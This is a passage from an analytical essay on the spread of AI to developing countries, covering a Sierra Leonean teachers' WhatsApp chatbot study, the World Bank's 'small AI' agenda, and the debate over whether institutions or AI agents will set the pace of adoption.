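| Share rated as containing inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

Only 2.2% of the web results came from Sierra Leonean sites. At the local price of $1.01 per gigabyte, data makes up the whole cost of the web results but less than a tenth of a cent of the $0.30 for AI. The rest is computing, which the project paid for, so AI shifts nearly all of the cost from the teacher to whoever runs the service. The total for AI had been $30.70 per thousand answers in early 2022 and $2.38 in 2023, so AI went from far more expensive than the web to far cheaper in about two years.

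For the accuracy ratings, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world and showed each of them ten questions, each with either a chatbot answer or the text of one search result. The teachers did not know which source they were rating. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot's answers 1.23 points higher than the search results for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness.

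The test put the search engine at a disadvantage because each rater saw one result picked at random from the top five, whereas a person searching would skip the poor ones. For 74% of questions, at least one of the five contained most of the ideas in the chatbot's answer, but a randomly chosen result did so only 46% of the time. Much of the saving in data comes from leaving out pictures, advertisements and code, which a plain-text website could do without AI. But few websites do this, and the researchers didn't count the data needed to load the list of search results, so the chatbot is currently cheaper for teachers.

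The results for use are less impressive. The median teacher sent about three messages a month, and the share of active teachers fell from 70% in the first month to roughly 25% by the seventeenth. In a typical month, 53% of teachers used the chatbot, but that figure excludes 60 teachers who never successfully sent a question after the training day. Including them lowers it to about 47%.

All of these teachers could already use WhatsApp, and 95% of those surveyed spoke English as a main language at home. They also had one to several hours of training, which helped because some teachers in the pilots had struggled to write questions the chatbot could answer usefully. The study therefore supports the idea that people can leapfrog the web, but it gives no evidence about people who have no device or who speak only a low-resource language.

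The researchers did not measure whether lessons improved. They cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs used a similar chatbot with mixed results, and those already doing well gained more. Two of the six researchers developed the Sierra Leonean chatbot at a company in which they own shares, but the four at Columbia University analysed the data.

### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank wants poor countries to build on examples like this one. It uses the term "small AI" for cheap tools that run on everyday devices and do one particular job, such as screening for a disease or advising farmers in a local language. Its *World Development Report 2026* argues that most developing countries can't realistically build the most advanced models and will gain most by adapting existing ones to local languages, institutions and needs. The report recommends offering these tools by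 text message and voice call so that people with basic phones can use them.

A voice-call service could directly reach the roughly 47% of Africans who have both a signal and a device, if it worked in their languages and they could afford the calls. It would not directly reach the similar share who have a signal but no device.

Small AI can still help people without a phone if someone else uses it for them. eTrade for all's *How the World Bank Group is scaling practical AI for development* describes handheld devices that help screen patients for tuberculosis without a constant broadband connection. One nurse with such a device could screen thousands of people, none of whom would need a phone or any digital skills. The World Bank adds that many of the gains so far come from AI that makes predictions, such as better weather forecasts for farmers, rather than from chatbots. In these cases a clinic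 or a ministry adopts AI, and far more people may benefit from it than use it.

The World Bank's argument that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies is weaker. It reports that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But about three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so half the traffic is less than their share of the population. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), low-income countries, with about 8% of the world's people, account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

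The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Apart from institutions, these are largely the gaps that have kept people off the internet. The World Bank also funds and promotes small AI, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding. The case is strongest for tools that require the least of their users. For other tools, closing these gaps may be nearly as hard as the development problem that AI is meant to help solve.

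### A technology that improves while it spreads

Phones also improved as they spread, but someone who could make calls in 2000 could still make them ten years later. AI is improving so fast that a country can gain users while the AI they use falls further behind the best available.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since the first models that reason before answering appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Suppose the typical user in some country was 18 months behind the best model when it improved by 6 points a year, and is only 12 months behind now:

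- Before: 1.5 years × 6 points = 9 points behind
- Now: 1 year × 14 points = 14 points behind

The gap has grown by more than half even though the delay has shrunk by a third. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pace, with the best models gaining 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI.

AI is easier to upgrade than a phone. A person with a 3G phone has to buy a new phone to use 4G, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without its users doing anything. The developers of the Sierra Leonean chatbot later switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the better and cheaper GPT-4o mini, and teachers could keep using the same WhatsApp contact. People who ask simple questions can therefore benefit from a better model immediately. The gap between what AI can do and how people use it is more likely to widen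 in advanced uses, where people have to change what they do to benefit.

Rapid improvement in AI also gives some adopters a reason to wait. A firm that spends a year building a system around one model may find that the next model can do the same job without that system. Someone who pays by the question loses nothing by starting now. Rapid improvement is therefore likely to slow adoption by firms but has little effect on individuals.

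### Models that are not on sale everywhere

The best AI models are not always on sale, whereas anyone with enough money could buy the best phone of 2010 in almost any country. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it was worried about misuse. Developers still keep some models for their own staff or offer them first to a few customers. Some also exclude countries, as OpenAI does with China, which has about a sixth of the world's people.

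Phones are only partly comparable to AI. In 2019, for example, American trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. But the phones still made calls and opened web pages, and buyers could choose another brand.

People who can't get a closed model can often use an open-weight one, which its developer lets anyone download and run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics processor, the kind found in gaming computers, were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Epoch AI's description of these models as accessible to billions of people is too optimistic for poor countries. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in 17 African countries in which only 17% of adults owned a computer. But a local company could run an open model on its own servers and offer it to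 people who have only a phone.

If open models stay about a year behind closed ones, exclusion from closed models delays most uses by about a year. The delay could grow, since Stanford HAI found that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025 after briefly closing. Limits on release are therefore likely to slow the spread of AI, but by less than the lack of a phone or a signal does.

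### Factories and electric motors

Most people who bought a phone could benefit from it the same day, without changing how they lived. A firm may have to reorganise before AI makes it much more productive, so the electric motor may be a better comparison for firms than the phone.

The economist Paul David, whose work on reapers appears earlier, described how factories switched from steam to electricity in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners packed machines close to the shaft, often on several floors, and placed them according to how much power they needed. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

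The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The redesign usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. In 1899, almost two decades after the first American power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached half roughly two decades later.

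Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, with three days spent reading and writing documents and seven spent waiting for approvals, inspections and payments. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, it takes 0.3 days instead of 3, and the customer waits 7.3 days instead of 10. To cut the wait to two days, the insurer has to change who approves a claim and when.

The comparison has limits, because AI doesn't need a new building and a firm can try it in one department for a few dollars. But the firm may still need new software, different staff and permission from a regulator. The employees who understand the old process best may also have the most to lose from changing it. On balance, the need to reorganise suggests the economic benefits will spread more slowly, even where most employees already use a chatbot.

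### Whether institutions or agents set the pace

The main dispute about the speed of AI diffusion is whether this kind of reorganisation will stay slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they still expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades.

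*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes AI's spread in stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn the methods into products, and people and firms then decide to adopt the products and adapt to them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest. In the paper's example from medicine, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found faster ways to test drugs safely.

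In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly argue that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) would not produce a bureaucracy that runs without humans.

Others argue that AI may learn to do the work of reorganising a firm. At an insurer, for example, someone has to map the procedures, write the new software, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. If agents can do all this, each better model will make adoption faster as well as more worthwhile.

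The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reports having heard no good reason why AI could not do any given thing a person can, "including manage other AIs". The post suggests that companies can get it there by paying people to record themselves doing a task and using the recordings to train the next model. *Observations about agent pricing*, on the blog of the investor Tomasz Tunguz, makes the narrower claim about adoption that agents are faster to train than new employees, because they can take in all the training material at once, and typically need less management. It adds that where workers are scarce, agents already sell for 75 to 100% of a human salary. Tunguz invests in technology, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and the price of an agent leaves out the time that staff spend checking its work.

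The number of AI agents is unlikely to limit the use of AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

theahura thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. That is an important part of it, and Narayanan partly agrees. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example if AI begins to improve itself. But two people could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how soon hospitals will let it. An agent might write an application for a drug trial in an hour, but the patients would still have to take the drug for months before anyone knew whether it was safe.

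Slow institutions matter less where new firms can replace old ones. In David's history, fast-growing industries that were building new plants could use individual motors sooner than those with old factories. Similarly, a new software company can organise itself around agents from its first day. Starting a new court system or national health service is much harder.

The most recent tests suggest that agents can't yet do the whole job on their own. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests, although AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check. These results are evidence against the claim that agents can already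 take over the work of adoption, but only weak evidence against the prediction that they will, because the agents in both tests were held back by their ability, which is improving quickly, rather than by institutions.

How much AI adoption depends on institutions matters especially for poor countries. Lawfare argues that institutions in the Global South often struggle to adapt, so some countries could be building agencies to manage very advanced AI while others are still extending the internet. If adoption can go only as fast as institutions adapt, poor countries will probably fall further behind in how much they gain from AI, even if their people use it. But if AI agents can do the work of adoption, firms there could use them as the programmers, accountants and managers they lack, as long as the firms have electricity and an internet connection.

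### Evidence that would separate the two views

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to keep rising. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to the World Bank, Narayanan notes that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. User counts don't help much either, since many people can try a chatbot while their employers change nothing. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into one release, even one that seems to favour their own view, such as the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

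The two views make different predictions about what happens inside firms.

| Measure | If institutions set the pace | If agents can do the work of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time from when AI can do a task to when half the firms in an industry use it for that task | Stays at many years | Shrinks with each generation of models |
| Staff hours needed to put an agent to work on a new job | Fall slowly | Fall almost as fast as AI improves |
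| Gap between old firms and new ones | Lasts for years | Closes quickly as agents reorganise the old firms |
| Gap between software and heavily regulated fields such as medicine | Stays wide unless the rules change | Narrows even under the existing rules |

Software alone is a poor test because both sides would expect rapid adoption there. Programmers can check much of the output automatically and rarely need a regulator's permission. Insurance, construction and public administration would be better tests.

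A randomised trial could test whether AI agents can handle adoption themselves. Researchers could give one group of firms agents with permission to redesign their procedures, a second group the same agents plus human consultants, and a third group neither. If the first group improved its output and costs as much as the second, the agents would be handling adoption without the consultants' help. If the consultants made a large difference, people would still be limiting adoption. The trial would have to run for a year or more, and researchers would need to repeat it with newer models, because a result from 2026 might no longer hold in 2028.
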